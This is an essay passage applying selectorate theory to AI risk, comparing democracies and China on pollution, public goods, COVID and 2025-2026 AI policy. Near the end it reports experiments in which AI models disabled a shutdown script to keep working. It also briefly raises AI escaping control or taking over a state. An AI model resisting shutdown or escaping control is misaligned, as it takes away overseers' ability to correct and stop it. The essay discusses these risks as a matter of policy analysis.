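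Neumayer found that earlier studies gave only weak evidence that democracies have better environmental outcomes. He suggests this is because governments don't control everything that affects pollution, their policies can take decades to work, and voters often can't measure the results. Voters who know this will judge a government by its promises instead. The link between democracy and outcomes was clearest for smoke and for sewage bacteria in rivers, which respond quickly to policy and are easy for voters to check.

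Bättig and Bernauer (2009), in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, measured both commitment and outcomes for up to 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. Their commitment score covers whether and how quickly a country ratified the UN climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, whether it submitted its climate report, and whether it paid its contributions on time. They adjusted for income, trade and other differences. The table converts their estimates to 100-point scales, where higher is always better for the climate.

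| What they measured | Effect of moving from China's level of democracy to Canada's |
| --- | --- |
| Commitment to the climate agreements | +19 points |
| Carbon dioxide per person | +6 points |
| Growth of carbon dioxide per person | +1.5 points, not statistically significant |
| Index of emissions and their trend, relative to income | −14 points |

Bättig and Bernauer consider the growth of emissions a fairer test than their level, because growth reflects what a government is doing now rather than how its economy developed earlier. Democracy made no detectable difference to emissions growth. They are cautious about the large negative result in the last row, which fossil fuel production heavily influences.

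Individual countries vary widely around these averages. Norway scored 83 out of 100 on commitment while its greenhouse gas emissions per person grew by 1.8 percent a year. The United States scored 63, slightly below China's 65, but its emissions per person were almost flat while China's grew by 4.4 percent a year. North Korea scored 52, but its emissions per person fell by 4.6 percent a year, presumably because its economy was shrinking.

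Cars may explain some of the difference between promises and results. Emissions from transport grew faster in democracies, though this estimate was on the edge of statistical significance. There was no clear difference in emissions from electricity and heat. A government can monitor a few large power stations more easily than millions of drivers, and elected leaders may be especially unwilling to restrict driving.

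Countries that faced greater climate change didn't make stronger commitments, and their emissions grew faster. But most countries emit too little for their own cuts to protect them, so even a ruler who feared climate change would have had little reason to act alone. The finding is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that rulers will pay to remove a danger to themselves.

### Does the advantage shrink with distance?

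Older studies linked democracy to cleaner city air but found little or no detectable effect on the growth of carbon dioxide emissions. Jana von Stein's *Democracy, Autocracy, and Everything in Between* (2020) complicates this. Using data from more than 150 countries, it separates free and fair elections from civil society, meaning citizens' freedom to form groups and campaign.

Holding the other constant, cleaner elections went with higher emissions of sulphur dioxide and greenhouse gases, while a stronger civil society went with lower emissions of both. The two estimates nearly cancel out for greenhouse gases (0.090 for elections and −0.115 for civil society), but for sulphur dioxide the link with elections is much stronger (0.556 and −0.295). Elections and civil society usually improve together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate, so von Stein also used a single democracy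 score as a check. By that score, more democratic countries did better on every measure except sulphur dioxide, though not always significantly. If the benefits of large coalitions simply faded with distance, sulphur dioxide should have shown one of the clearest advantages.

The conflict with Bernauer and Koubi may arise because they measured the concentration of sulphur dioxide in city air, while von Stein measured national emissions. A leader who wants urban votes might clean a city's air by moving a power station or building a taller chimney, which shifts the gas onto other people without reducing national emissions.

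Von Stein's explanation is that elections make governments do what citizens want, and citizens don't always want less pollution. Voters who lack electricity may prefer a coal plant. At high incomes, elections were associated with relatively less sulphur dioxide, but their estimated association with greenhouse gases did not change significantly with income. Rich voters seem to demand clean air for themselves more readily than a stable climate for everyone, as the older studies also suggest.

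| | Who benefits, and when | Did democracies or large coalitions do better? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air in cities | Residents, soon | Yes in Bernauer and Koubi; in Cao and Ward, only with a capable state and durable regime |
| National sulphur dioxide emissions | Residents and neighbouring countries, soon | No clear advantage in von Stein |
| Commitment to environmental treaties | Mostly people abroad and later generations, if governments keep their promises | Yes in Neumayer and in Bättig and Bernauer |
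| Growth of carbon dioxide emissions | Mostly people abroad and later generations | No detectable difference in Bättig and Bernauer |

The distance of the people who benefit explains only part of this pattern. Democracies join climate treaties earlier than other governments and file their reports more reliably, which they wouldn't do if they ignored foreigners and later generations. Their advantage shrinks more when governments have to carry out their promises than when the benefits go to foreigners instead of citizens.

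### Where AI risk would lie

Reducing catastrophic AI risk, like cutting carbon dioxide, mostly protects people abroad. The danger from AI could arrive within a few years, which should give leaders more reason to act, but progress is even harder to see. Scientists can calculate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, but they have no such measure for AI risk. By Neumayer's reasoning, voters would therefore judge their government by its promises. Large-coalition governments would probably sign more AI agreements, found more safety institutes and publish more reports than small-coalition ones, without necessarily reducing the danger more. Comparing governments by how many AI agreements they sign would therefore make democracies look safer than they are.

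The comparison with climate change is also misleading about what a country can achieve alone and whom restraint would affect. Most countries can hardly protect themselves by cutting their own greenhouse gas emissions, but the United States and China could each noticeably reduce its own risk from advanced AI. Limits on training the largest models would affect a small number of companies and data centres, much as limits on power stations affect few operators, so a leader with a large coalition could impose them without angering most voters. Restrictions on everyday AI use would affect far more people and could be as unpopular as restrictions on driving.

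Pollution also builds up slowly enough for governments to change course. In many countries it has risen during industrialisation and fallen once people grew richer. Ward and colleagues expect an autocrat to favour environmental protection once dirty air and water limit his revenue more than a shortage of roads does. In 2012, before China's campaign against smog began, they thought the country might be near that point. A ruler who waited for AI to cause comparable damage before acting might have no chance to correct the mistake.

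Finally, pollution seldom threatens the ruler. As Bättig and Bernauer point out, members of a ruling elite can move to a cleaner district or another country. Ward and colleagues' model assumes that only private goods help a ruler stay in office, so environmental protection is worth no more to him than the revenue it brings in. Pollution data therefore can't show how much a ruler would spend to protect himself from loss of control over AI, and neither can the record of accidents that spared Soviet leaders.

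## Why does China provide so many public goods with a small coalition?

China's leaders could escape dirty air by moving to a cleaner district, but they have cleaned the capital's air anyway. Fine particles, which are small enough to lodge deep in the lungs, averaged about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in Beijing in 2013. The average fell to 58 by 2017 and to about 30 by 2024. Delhi, the capital of a large democracy, still averages around 100.

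Selectorate theory predicts that China would provide few public goods, because its leader depends on a small group at the top of the Communist Party and could replace the group's members from a party of about 100 million. Gallagher and Hanson point out that the theory predicts a country like North Korea, which had the same W and S as China for nearly the whole period covered by the 2003 scores. The mismatch is awkward because the idea of a selectorate comes from Susan Shirk's study of economic reform in China, as Hanson and Gallagher note.

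### How far ahead is China?

India is the natural comparison because it is the only democracy of similar size and was also very poor in 1978, when China began its market reforms.

| | China | India |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life expectancy, 1978 | 63.1 years | 52.4 years |
| Life expectancy, 2023 | 78.0 years | 72.0 years |
| People living on less than $3 a day | Almost none | 5.3% |
| People living on less than $8.30 a day | 15.2% | More than 80% |
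| People with electricity, 2014 | 100% | 85.1% |

China led India in health before its economic boom. The World Bank's *Life Expectancy at Birth, Total for China* and *Life Expectancy at Birth, Total for India* show that people in China lived nearly 11 years longer in 1978, a gap that has since narrowed to six. China wasn't richer than India at the time, and according to Data For India's *The World Bank's estimates of poverty in India*, extreme poverty was more common in China until the 2000s. Mao Zedong's government had trained village health workers and vaccinated widely. It had also caused one of the worst famines in history, during which Chinese life expectancy fell to 33 years, 12 below India's.

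The lead in incomes came later. The World Bank's *China* credits growth since 1978 with lifting almost 800 million people out of extreme poverty. The World Bank's *Lifting 800 million people out of poverty* (2022), which presents a joint study with the Chinese government, puts this at close to three-quarters of the worldwide fall. The Kiel Institute's *China's Economic Transformation and Poverty Reduction* attributes China's fall in poverty to sustained growth and economic change. Farmers earned most of the extra income themselves once the state let them sell their crops and take factory jobs, so the government did not supply most of this gain as a public good.

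Infrastructure is closer to the textbook idea of a public good. IndiaSpend's *In 2014, India Better Only Than Bangladesh Among Neighbouring Nations* reports that everyone in China had electricity by 2014. India, a democracy, reached 99.2 percent in 2022, according to Macrotrends' *India Electricity Access 1993-2025*. China also leads in railways. Xinhua's *China adds 1,625 km of new rail lines* (2026) puts its network at 165,000 kilometres at the end of 2025, including more than 50,000 kilometres of high-speed line. India is still building its first high-speed line.

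Some of China's advantage over India reflects higher income, so countries with similar incomes are a fairer comparison. The World Bank's *Life Expectancy at Birth, Total for Upper Middle Income Countries* gives an average of 76.0 years in 2019, compared with 77.9 in China. China has about half the group's people, so the other countries must have averaged about 74. China is also one of the group's richer members, which accounts for part of the gap, but its life expectancy is still somewhat higher than its income would suggest.

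Countries with similarly small coalitions have had very different results. Vietnam, like China, has ended extreme poverty, and about one in five of its people lives on less than $8.30 a day, a share similar to China's. North Korea, by contrast, had a famine in the 1990s.

### Unrest, growth and promotion

A ruler may look after people outside his coalition because they might overthrow him. Between 1997 and 2001, Chinese state firms laid off more than 30 million workers, who had expected jobs for life, and many observers predicted an upheaval. Hanson and Gallagher describe how the government often gave strikers their back wages and pensions while arresting the organisers, and greatly expanded income support in cities. Only a handful of protests united workers from different workplaces, and none spread across regions. This mixture of welfare and repression worked, though the revolutionary-threat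 model leaves it out.

Fear of unrest explains why help went to people who could cause trouble, but not why North Korea's rulers, who also have much to fear, relied so much more on repression. Hanson and Gallagher suggest that organisation is part of the answer. China's party cells, official trade union and neighbourhood committees could find out who was angry, pay most of them and report the rest to the police. A state without such a network might have to either pay everyone or frighten them all.

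A party that expects to rule for decades also has a stake in the growth of the whole economy, which gives it a reason to build power stations and railways. But a long horizon helps only if the ruler also knows which policies work. The party was no less secure in 1958, when Mao launched the campaign that led to the famine, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea for three generations. A stake in growth also can't explain China's lead in life expectancy in 1978, because growth had hardly begun.

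The promotion system is a more specific explanation. Hanson and Gallagher cite Susan Whiting's finding that superiors judged local officials mainly on economic growth and foreign investment. A mayor who wanted a better post therefore built roads and courted factories, whatever residents thought of him, and had an incentive to ignore air pollution.

Air quality makes a good test because the leadership changed the target without enlarging its coalition. In 2013 it ordered Beijing to reduce fine particles to around 60 micrograms per cubic metre by 2017 and set percentage cuts for other regions. Beijing reached 58. Some officials pursued the target so hard that in the winter of 2017 they removed coal stoves in the surrounding province before gas had arrived, leaving homes and schools without heat.

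Targets of this kind depend on honest measurement. In Xi'an, environmental officials stuffed gauze into air monitors to lower the readings. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone et al., 2022) found that recorded levels of larger particles jumped by 35 percent when the central government installed monitors that reported automatically. Local officials had apparently been hiding about a quarter of the pollution. As with the mine-safety quotas, though, there was real improvement as well as manipulation, and satellite measurements show that the air is cleaner.

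Promotion targets explain how China's leaders get officials to pursue their goals better than they explain why the leaders chose those goals. The leaders who made economic growth the target could have chosen something worse, and they added clean air only after years of public anger about smog. They may have chosen these targets because they feared unrest, and ambitious officials then met them to win promotion.

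### Railways as favours

Building a railway can reward a ruler's supporters with contracts as well as serve passengers. China invested 601.2 billion yuan, about $89 billion, in railways in the first nine months of 2026, and some of that money went to suppliers of steel and concrete. In 2013 a Beijing court convicted Liu Zhijun, a former railway minister, of taking 64.6 million yuan in bribes, some of them from people he had helped to win contracts.

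The earlier illustration of the selectorate model can be extended to show how much this matters. Suppose a fraction f of whatever the ruler spends on the public good reaches his supporters as profit. He would have had to reward them somehow, so each unit of the public good really costs him only (1 − f)p. Its share of his spending becomes

W / [(1 − f) × (W + (1 − f)p)]

For a ruler with ten supporters and a price of 100, the share is 9 percent if supporters get none of the money, 14 percent if they get a fifth of it and 33 percent if they get half. (The formula fails when f is very high, because the ruler can't spend more than his whole budget.)

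That result assumes that supporters collect profits that other contractors would have made. If they pad the bills instead, the price rises by as much as the ruler recovers, and he builds no more railway than before. Favours in contracts therefore explain large construction budgets better than they explain working railways. They explain the campaign against smog even less well, because it created some contracts for filters and gas pipes but closed many mills and mines whose owners had political connections.

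### Size or membership?

The scores may also underestimate the size of China's coalition. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, has 24 members, but the Central Committee that formally elects it had 205 full members when it took office in 2022. Shirk argued that each body holds the other to account, since Politburo members decide who joins the Central Committee and then need its support. As with Singapore, the theory's prediction depends on which body one counts. In the illustration, increasing the number of supporters from 24 to 205 raises the share of the ruler's spending that goes to the public good from 19 to 67 percent.

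Changes over time are harder to explain in this way. Xi Jinping has concentrated power since 2012. He removed the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018 and filled the party's top committee with allies in 2022. By most accounts W shrank, yet over roughly the same period Beijing's fine particles fell by two-thirds and the high-speed rail network grew about fivefold. *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* also challenges the focus on coalition size, arguing that only a small group of insiders can restrain a dictator because a large one has trouble agreeing. If so, adding insiders could leave him freer.

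Hanson and Gallagher explain this by who belongs to the coalition. They compare what they call developmental states, whose rulers made industrial growth a national goal and steered private business towards it. Rulers in Taiwan and South Korea had strong reasons to do this, because both faced a communist rival that claimed their territory and neither had oil or minerals to live on. Political scientists call this "systemic vulnerability". But North Korea and Mao's China were also poor and threatened, and their rulers wanted industry just as much. Those rulers relied on party, military and planning officials, whose power came from running state factories. Taiwan and South Korea had already broken up the big estates, so landlords couldn't block change, and their exporters needed stable prices and healthy workers who could read.

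After 1978, China's leaders deliberately changed who belonged to their coalition. Deng Xiaoping sent dozens of officials abroad to see how far South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore had moved ahead. The central government let provinces keep more of the revenue they raised, so provincial officials profited from reform and defended it against the planners in Beijing. Provincial officials also gained influence in the Central Committee. The top committee added only two members, going from seven to nine in 2002, long after the boom had begun.

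This is the most convincing explanation for the change in 1978, because it accounts for both the timing and the contrast with North Korea. It's also the hardest to test in advance, because without a separate measure of what insiders want, one can always infer after a decade of growth that they wanted it. Predictions based on the 2003 scores could at least be proved wrong, and in this region they were. Gallagher and Hanson note that the Philippines had a larger coalition than Taiwan or South Korea between 1950 and 1970 but grew more slowly.

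### COVID-19

The pandemic is a difficult case for every explanation, because the same leadership performed badly, then well, then badly again within three years.

On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new pneumonia. City officials then reported no new cases for almost two weeks, while the city and province held their annual political meetings. The promotion system fits this phase best, because an official whose career depends on growth and calm gains little by announcing an outbreak that might fade by itself. The rulers' fear of unrest made matters worse, because it is also why China had no free press that Li could alert.

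Once the leadership accepted the danger, it acted quickly, sealing off Wuhan, a city of 11 million, on 23 January. From then on, officials had to aim for zero cases and could lose their posts if an outbreak spread. They tested whole cities and confined people to their homes. The World Health Organization later estimated that about as many people died in China in 2020 and 2021 as would have died without a pandemic. It estimated 4.7 million extra deaths in India, with a range from 3.3 to 6.5 million, which the Indian government disputes, and about 930,000 in the United States.

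| Life expectancy | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 77.9 | 78.1 | 78.0 |
| India | 70.7 | 67.3 | 72.0 |
| High-income countries | 80.2 | 78.8 | 80.1 |

The last row comes from the World Bank's *Life Expectancy at Birth, Total for High Income Countries*, which covers mostly democracies. For two years, China's small-coalition government protected its people better than most of those countries did.

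Promotion targets explain how China carried this out, but not why leaders who had long rewarded growth were willing to close factories to protect mainly old people with no vote. One plausible reason is that they feared overwhelmed hospitals would discredit the party. Another is that they wanted to protect themselves, since most of the Politburo were in their sixties and the virus is far more dangerous at that age. However, they could have isolated themselves with far less disruption.

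In late November 2022 a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Ürümqi, and crowds in several cities blamed the COVID lockdowns and demanded that they end. On 7 December the government abruptly dropped most of its controls. Fear of unrest fits the timing, but the policy may also have been close to collapse, because infections had already reached record levels and local governments were running short of money for testing.

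Neither explanation accounts for how badly the government had prepared. When the protests began, about a third of people over 80 had not had two doses of vaccine, and about 60 percent had not had a booster. Officials had lost their jobs over infections, but few had reason to fear that leaving old people in their district unvaccinated would hurt their careers, and old people were unlikely to riot.

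Nobody knows how many people died after China ended its zero-COVID policy. The authorities reported about 83,000 hospital deaths by early February 2023. *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du et al., 2023) used an epidemic model to estimate 1.41 million deaths, with a range of 1.14 to 1.73 million. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao et al., 2023) used university obituaries and internet searches for words connected with death to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths in two months among people aged 30 and over. Its range is wide, from 0.71 to 4.43 million, because staff at a few universities are a poor sample of the country.

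The government left the number of cremations out of its published statistics for late 2022, which made it difficult to estimate deaths more accurately. It had tracked infections very closely to meet its zero-COVID target, but it counted deaths poorly after dropping that target.

The two central estimates work out to 1.0 to 1.3 deaths per 1,000 people, compared with roughly 3.4 in India and 2.8 in the United States over the first two years of the pandemic. China probably lost a smaller share of its people than either country despite its disastrous exit, unless the top of Xiao and colleagues' range is right. Vaccinating the old first would have saved many more lives.

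### Is the theory wrong?

China alone can't refute a claim about averages, but it does refute the stronger claim that coalition size largely determines what a government does. The famine, the early gains in health, the smog and the clean-up all happened under leaders with small coalitions. Better measurement of W would help the stronger claim only if it showed the coalition growing before each improvement, and the coalition seems to have shrunk under Xi.

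China is better described as an exception that other variables can explain. Its provision of public goods depended on who sat in the coalition, what the central government measured and how much trouble the public could cause. Adding those variables lets the theory account for China, but coalition size (W) alone then predicts much less.

For catastrophic AI risk, the variation in a government's performance may matter more than the average. Voters and newspapers in India have tolerated more everyday poverty and illness than China's rulers have, but independent India has had no famine on the scale of the one under Mao. A country that is usually governed well but occasionally makes an enormous mistake can still have the higher life expectancy, yet it would be a worrying place to manage a technology with which one mistake might be irreversible.

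### Would the same motives work for AI?

Public anger pushed the government to clean the air because people could see the smog and their children were coughing. No one in China has yet been killed by an AI system that escaped control. Unrest is more likely to follow job losses or a chatbot scandal, so a government that fears unrest would spend money on those problems.

Promotion targets are even less promising at present, because the government's numerical target for AI is for adoption, not safety. Without a direct measure of the risk, Beijing could judge officials only on substitutes, such as how many models have passed a test or how many incidents a province has reported. A province can easily keep its incident count low by not looking for incidents, just as Wuhan reported no new cases because it wasn't looking for them.

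Contracts would favour safety measures that companies can sell. A national monitoring platform or a fortified data centre would bring revenue to well-connected firms, so China may well build plenty of both, but delaying a dangerous model brings in no revenue for anyone. The coalition's membership could have the same effect. Exporters wanted healthy workers, which also benefited the public, but officials and firms that profit from AI have no similar reason to want it developed slowly.

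The party's long horizon is the explanation that applies best to AI risk, because the party would lose everything if an AI system took over the state. It would have this motive even without public pressure or a target, but it needs accurate information to act on it. The party had just as much to lose in 1958, when local officials reported record harvests to please their superiors and the state took grain from villages that were about to starve.

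## Why might democracies also underprovide global safety?

Elections mainly protect people at home. A free press might have exposed the false harvest reports of 1958, and voters might have removed the leaders who believed them. But a leader's winning coalition, however large, consists of people in his own country. Under selectorate theory, he therefore has no reason to protect foreigners or people not yet born unless his voters care about them.

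### What 4 percent of the world would pay for

Suppose an AI safety measure would cost the United States $100 billion and is worth $50 to each of the world's 8 billion people. The world would gain $400 billion, four times the cost. But only about 4 percent of those people, or 320 million, are Americans, so each American would pay about $312 for a benefit worth $50. If everyone on earth benefits equally, a country of this size that pays for a measure alone gains only when the worldwide benefit is more than 25 times the cost.

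Voters who care about foreigners would accept a worse deal for themselves. If Americans valued a dollar's benefit to a foreigner at 5 cents, the measure would be worth about $35 billion to them, still too little to justify its cost. They would have to value that dollar at about 22 cents for the measure to be worthwhile. Counting people not yet born would make the measure worth more to the world, but not to a president whose voters think only of themselves.

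The president still counts far more of the benefit than a small-coalition ruler would, and ignoring benefits to foreigners matters less when the danger is large. At the earlier price of $10,000 for a one-in-a-thousand cut in the chance of death, Americans would gain from spending the $100 billion if it cut their own risk by more than one in 32,000, while the world would gain from a cut of only one in 800,000. A purely national calculation therefore rejects measures worth taking only when the cut in risk falls between those two figures. Anyone who thinks AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everybody should be able to find measures that pass even the stricter national test. If a government whose voters believed this still did little, the explanation would have to be something other than its disregard for benefits to foreigners.

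Democracies' readiness to join climate agreements suggests that some voters care about people abroad, but democracies' emissions grew about as fast as other countries'. Voters may be much more willing to have their country sign an agreement than to pay $312.

### Do voters reward prevention?

Even a measure that mostly protects citizens may win no votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each of 3,141 counties with itself over time. When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on the vote.

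Healy and Malhotra nevertheless estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. They also calculate that $27,000 of relief won the president's party one extra vote. The same sum spent on preparedness would have prevented about $400,000 of damage and won no votes. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

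Voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so impatience doesn't seem to be the main reason. Who received the money mattered more. Voters rewarded payments to individuals, such as compensation for a farmer's lost crops, but not relief that served a whole community, such as clearing debris. This is hard to reconcile with selectorate theory, which predicts that a leader with tens of millions of supporters will win them with public goods. It fits Arena and Nicoletti's objection that a public good gives a supporter little reason to be loyal.

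Gilens, Mendelberg and Short reply in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024) that voters want prevention and would reward it. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20 percent wanted the opposite. The survey also described a governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for more disaster spending. The governor gained 3.3 times as much support when the money went to prevention as when it went to relief. In real elections, voters approved nine of 11 state referendums on disaster prevention, a slightly higher approval rate than referendums in general have.

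The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the survey told people what the governor had done, which voters seldom know in real life. Floods and relief efforts get heavy news coverage, but a dam that holds rarely does. Even people who know about the dam can't see the flood it prevented. Engineers spent years correcting the millennium bug, and when very little failed on 1 January 2000, many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated. Politicians may also misread the public. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention.

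Better-informed voters might not be enough to fix underspending on prevention. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model fully rational voters who know that their leaders spend too little on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates. The model assumes that voters don't know politicians' motives. When a leader proposes a sea wall, for example, voters can't easily tell whether the leader fears floods or wants to reward a builder.

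A free press can help with both problems by reporting on neglected dams and dishonest contracts. But journalists also prefer dramatic events. Healy and Malhotra mention research from India that found politicians responded more aggressively to crises where the media were more active, but this is evidence about relief, not prevention. AI may be easier to cover than dams, because an AI agent that breaks out of a test makes news before anyone has died.

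### Companies that stand to lose

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little to gain. Suppose a safety rule would cost three AI companies $1 billion each and is worth $20 to every American. The country would gain $6.4 billion and lose $3 billion. Each company could sensibly spend millions fighting the rule, while hardly any citizen would spend an afternoon defending it. This is missing from selectorate theory, which counts supporters and treats them as alike, because a company can also offer a politician money for a campaign that reaches millions of voters.

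President Trump's executive order on AI of June 2026 may be an example. According to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology industry figures. The May draft let developers give the government access to a new model up to 90 days before release. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the final version cut this to 30 days. But Trump may have needed little persuading, since PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) attributes the delay to his own concern that the policy could dull America's technological edge.

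The industry is also divided. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports such rules.

Courts and independent agencies can limit what companies obtain from politicians. A court can force a company to obey a rule that the president would rather ignore, and an agency with its own budget and legal duties can work on prevention even when prevention wins no votes. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 percent of American voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

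However, agencies and courts need laws to enforce. An analysis in the journal Just Security notes that Trump's order cited no statute that would support compulsory licensing, and that courts would have blocked any attempt to impose it. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings have also left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models that anyone can download. Judges who can protect the public from a president who ignores a safety law can therefore also protect companies when a president tries to regulate them without one.

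### What the United States did

On the day he returned to office in January 2025, Trump revoked a requirement that developers report to the government on their most powerful models. The order he signed on 2 June 2026 revived much of it in voluntary form, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) points out. The new order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing.

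Ten days later the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models (Lee 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the version open to the public. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. In the meantime OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to users vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could help Chinese competitors.

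A leader with a large coalition was evidently willing to take leading AI models off the market, at least for a few weeks. But a ban on use by foreigners provides safety as a club good for Americans. It keeps a powerful hacking tool from foreign spies and criminals, but also from foreign hospitals that could use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. By itself, the ban does nothing about an AI system that escapes control inside an American data centre.

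A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that the administration was also punishing Anthropic, which had insisted on safeguards for military use of its models. The government's secrecy makes this hard to judge. It reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. If nobody can check the rules, even a president with a large coalition can turn permission to release a model into a private good, giving it to companies he likes and withholding it from others.

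On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump that commits them to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. Like the outside assessors whom Chinese developers may hire, these auditors will depend on the companies they inspect.

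Some American states have gone further, including California and New York, which have laws on the most advanced models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). California's law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who warn the authorities of catastrophic dangers. Trump had told federal agencies to challenge state AI rules, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

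### What Americans wanted

Four polls from 2026 show how far federal policy was from public opinion: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), an Associated Press poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and *The AI Safety Majority* by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group.

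| What Americans told pollsters | Poll | What the federal government did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed AI | Quinnipiac University Poll | Agreed voluntary audits with six companies |
| 89% would make companies publish safety test results for their most powerful systems | Verasight | Set up a voluntary review and kept its framework secret |
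| 80% would let the federal government block a risky system | Verasight | Ruled out licensing, then used export controls against two models |
| 64% think AI is developing too fast | Fortune | Opposed a slowdown |
| 16% would bar states from regulating AI | AI Policy Institute | Told agencies to challenge state rules |

In a survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). This weakens the argument that Trump was only doing what voters wanted when he cited China as a reason not to slow down.

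Voters can agree with a policy without choosing a president because of it, so a president may pay less attention to majorities this large than selectorate theory would suggest. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66 percent wanted more regulation, but only 21 percent put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, compared with 61 percent for inflation and the cost of living. The Associated Press poll suggests that unhappy voters also had no obvious alternative. Although 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, few people thought either party would handle it better.

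The public also worries about many things besides catastrophe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. A president could satisfy many of these voters by fighting scams and cyberattacks. None of the questions in the table asked Americans to give up anything for foreigners, so the answers are weak evidence of whether voters would support the $312 payment.

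But voters' priorities are changing quickly. The share who put AI in their top five rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026 and 21 percent in October. The June order came before most of this rise. Alarm in Washington about Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills that Anthropic introduced in April, explains the order better than public pressure does. The accord came in the middle of the rise, five weeks before the midterm elections, so voters may have influenced it more.

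### What the European Union did

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The code of practice accompanying the Act lists loss of control among the risks developers should assess.

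The Commission has been less firm about the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, which were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed postponing these rules by up to 16 months but kept the main duties on the most powerful models.

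This pattern could arise because the winning coalition includes only people inside the border. Most of the leading models come from the United States and China, so strict rules for them place little burden on European voters. The rules on high-risk uses burden European banks, employers and manufacturers. The Commission gave a less political reason, which was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Both explanations may be true.

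Whatever the motive, people outside Europe benefit too, because a developer that tests a model for the European market will usually sell the same model elsewhere. The national limit on W can therefore help foreigners when the companies that pay for a rule are also foreign.

But Europe can't make itself safe through regulation if it has no access to the models. On 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, and within two weeks the United States restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's newest models. Conner notes that it is also unclear whether the American framework allows companies to share models with foreign governments. An American president gains few votes by helping European officials look for dangers, even though Americans would be safer if those officials found one.

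### More safety, or a different kind?

The American and European record is better evidence that large coalitions change the kind of safety a government provides than that they increase the amount. Trump was no more willing than China's leaders to slow AI development, and his administration's secret reviews resemble the scrutiny that small-coalition rulers prefer. The clearest difference is California's protection for whistleblowers and its requirement to publish safety plans. A ruler who fears his own citizens would have reason to avoid both. The AI Act's enforceable duties are a weaker contrast, because China also has binding AI rules, though these mainly concern political content.

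Openness also helps people whom voters never considered. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group, published experiments in which AI models disabled a shutdown script so that they could continue a task. China's 2026 safety framework describes the same behaviour as a reason for stronger controls. Chinese regulators could learn from the research because American researchers were free to publish embarrassing findings about their country's leading companies, whether or not Americans cared about people in China.

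## What if AI reduces the number of supporters a ruler needs?

American researchers can publish embarrassing findings partly because no president can govern without the cooperation of millions of people, many of whom would refuse to help silence critics. Selectorate theory's basic model treats the size of the winning coalition (W) as fixed in each country. AI could shrink that coalition by doing the work of soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, so a ruler would no longer need their cooperation.

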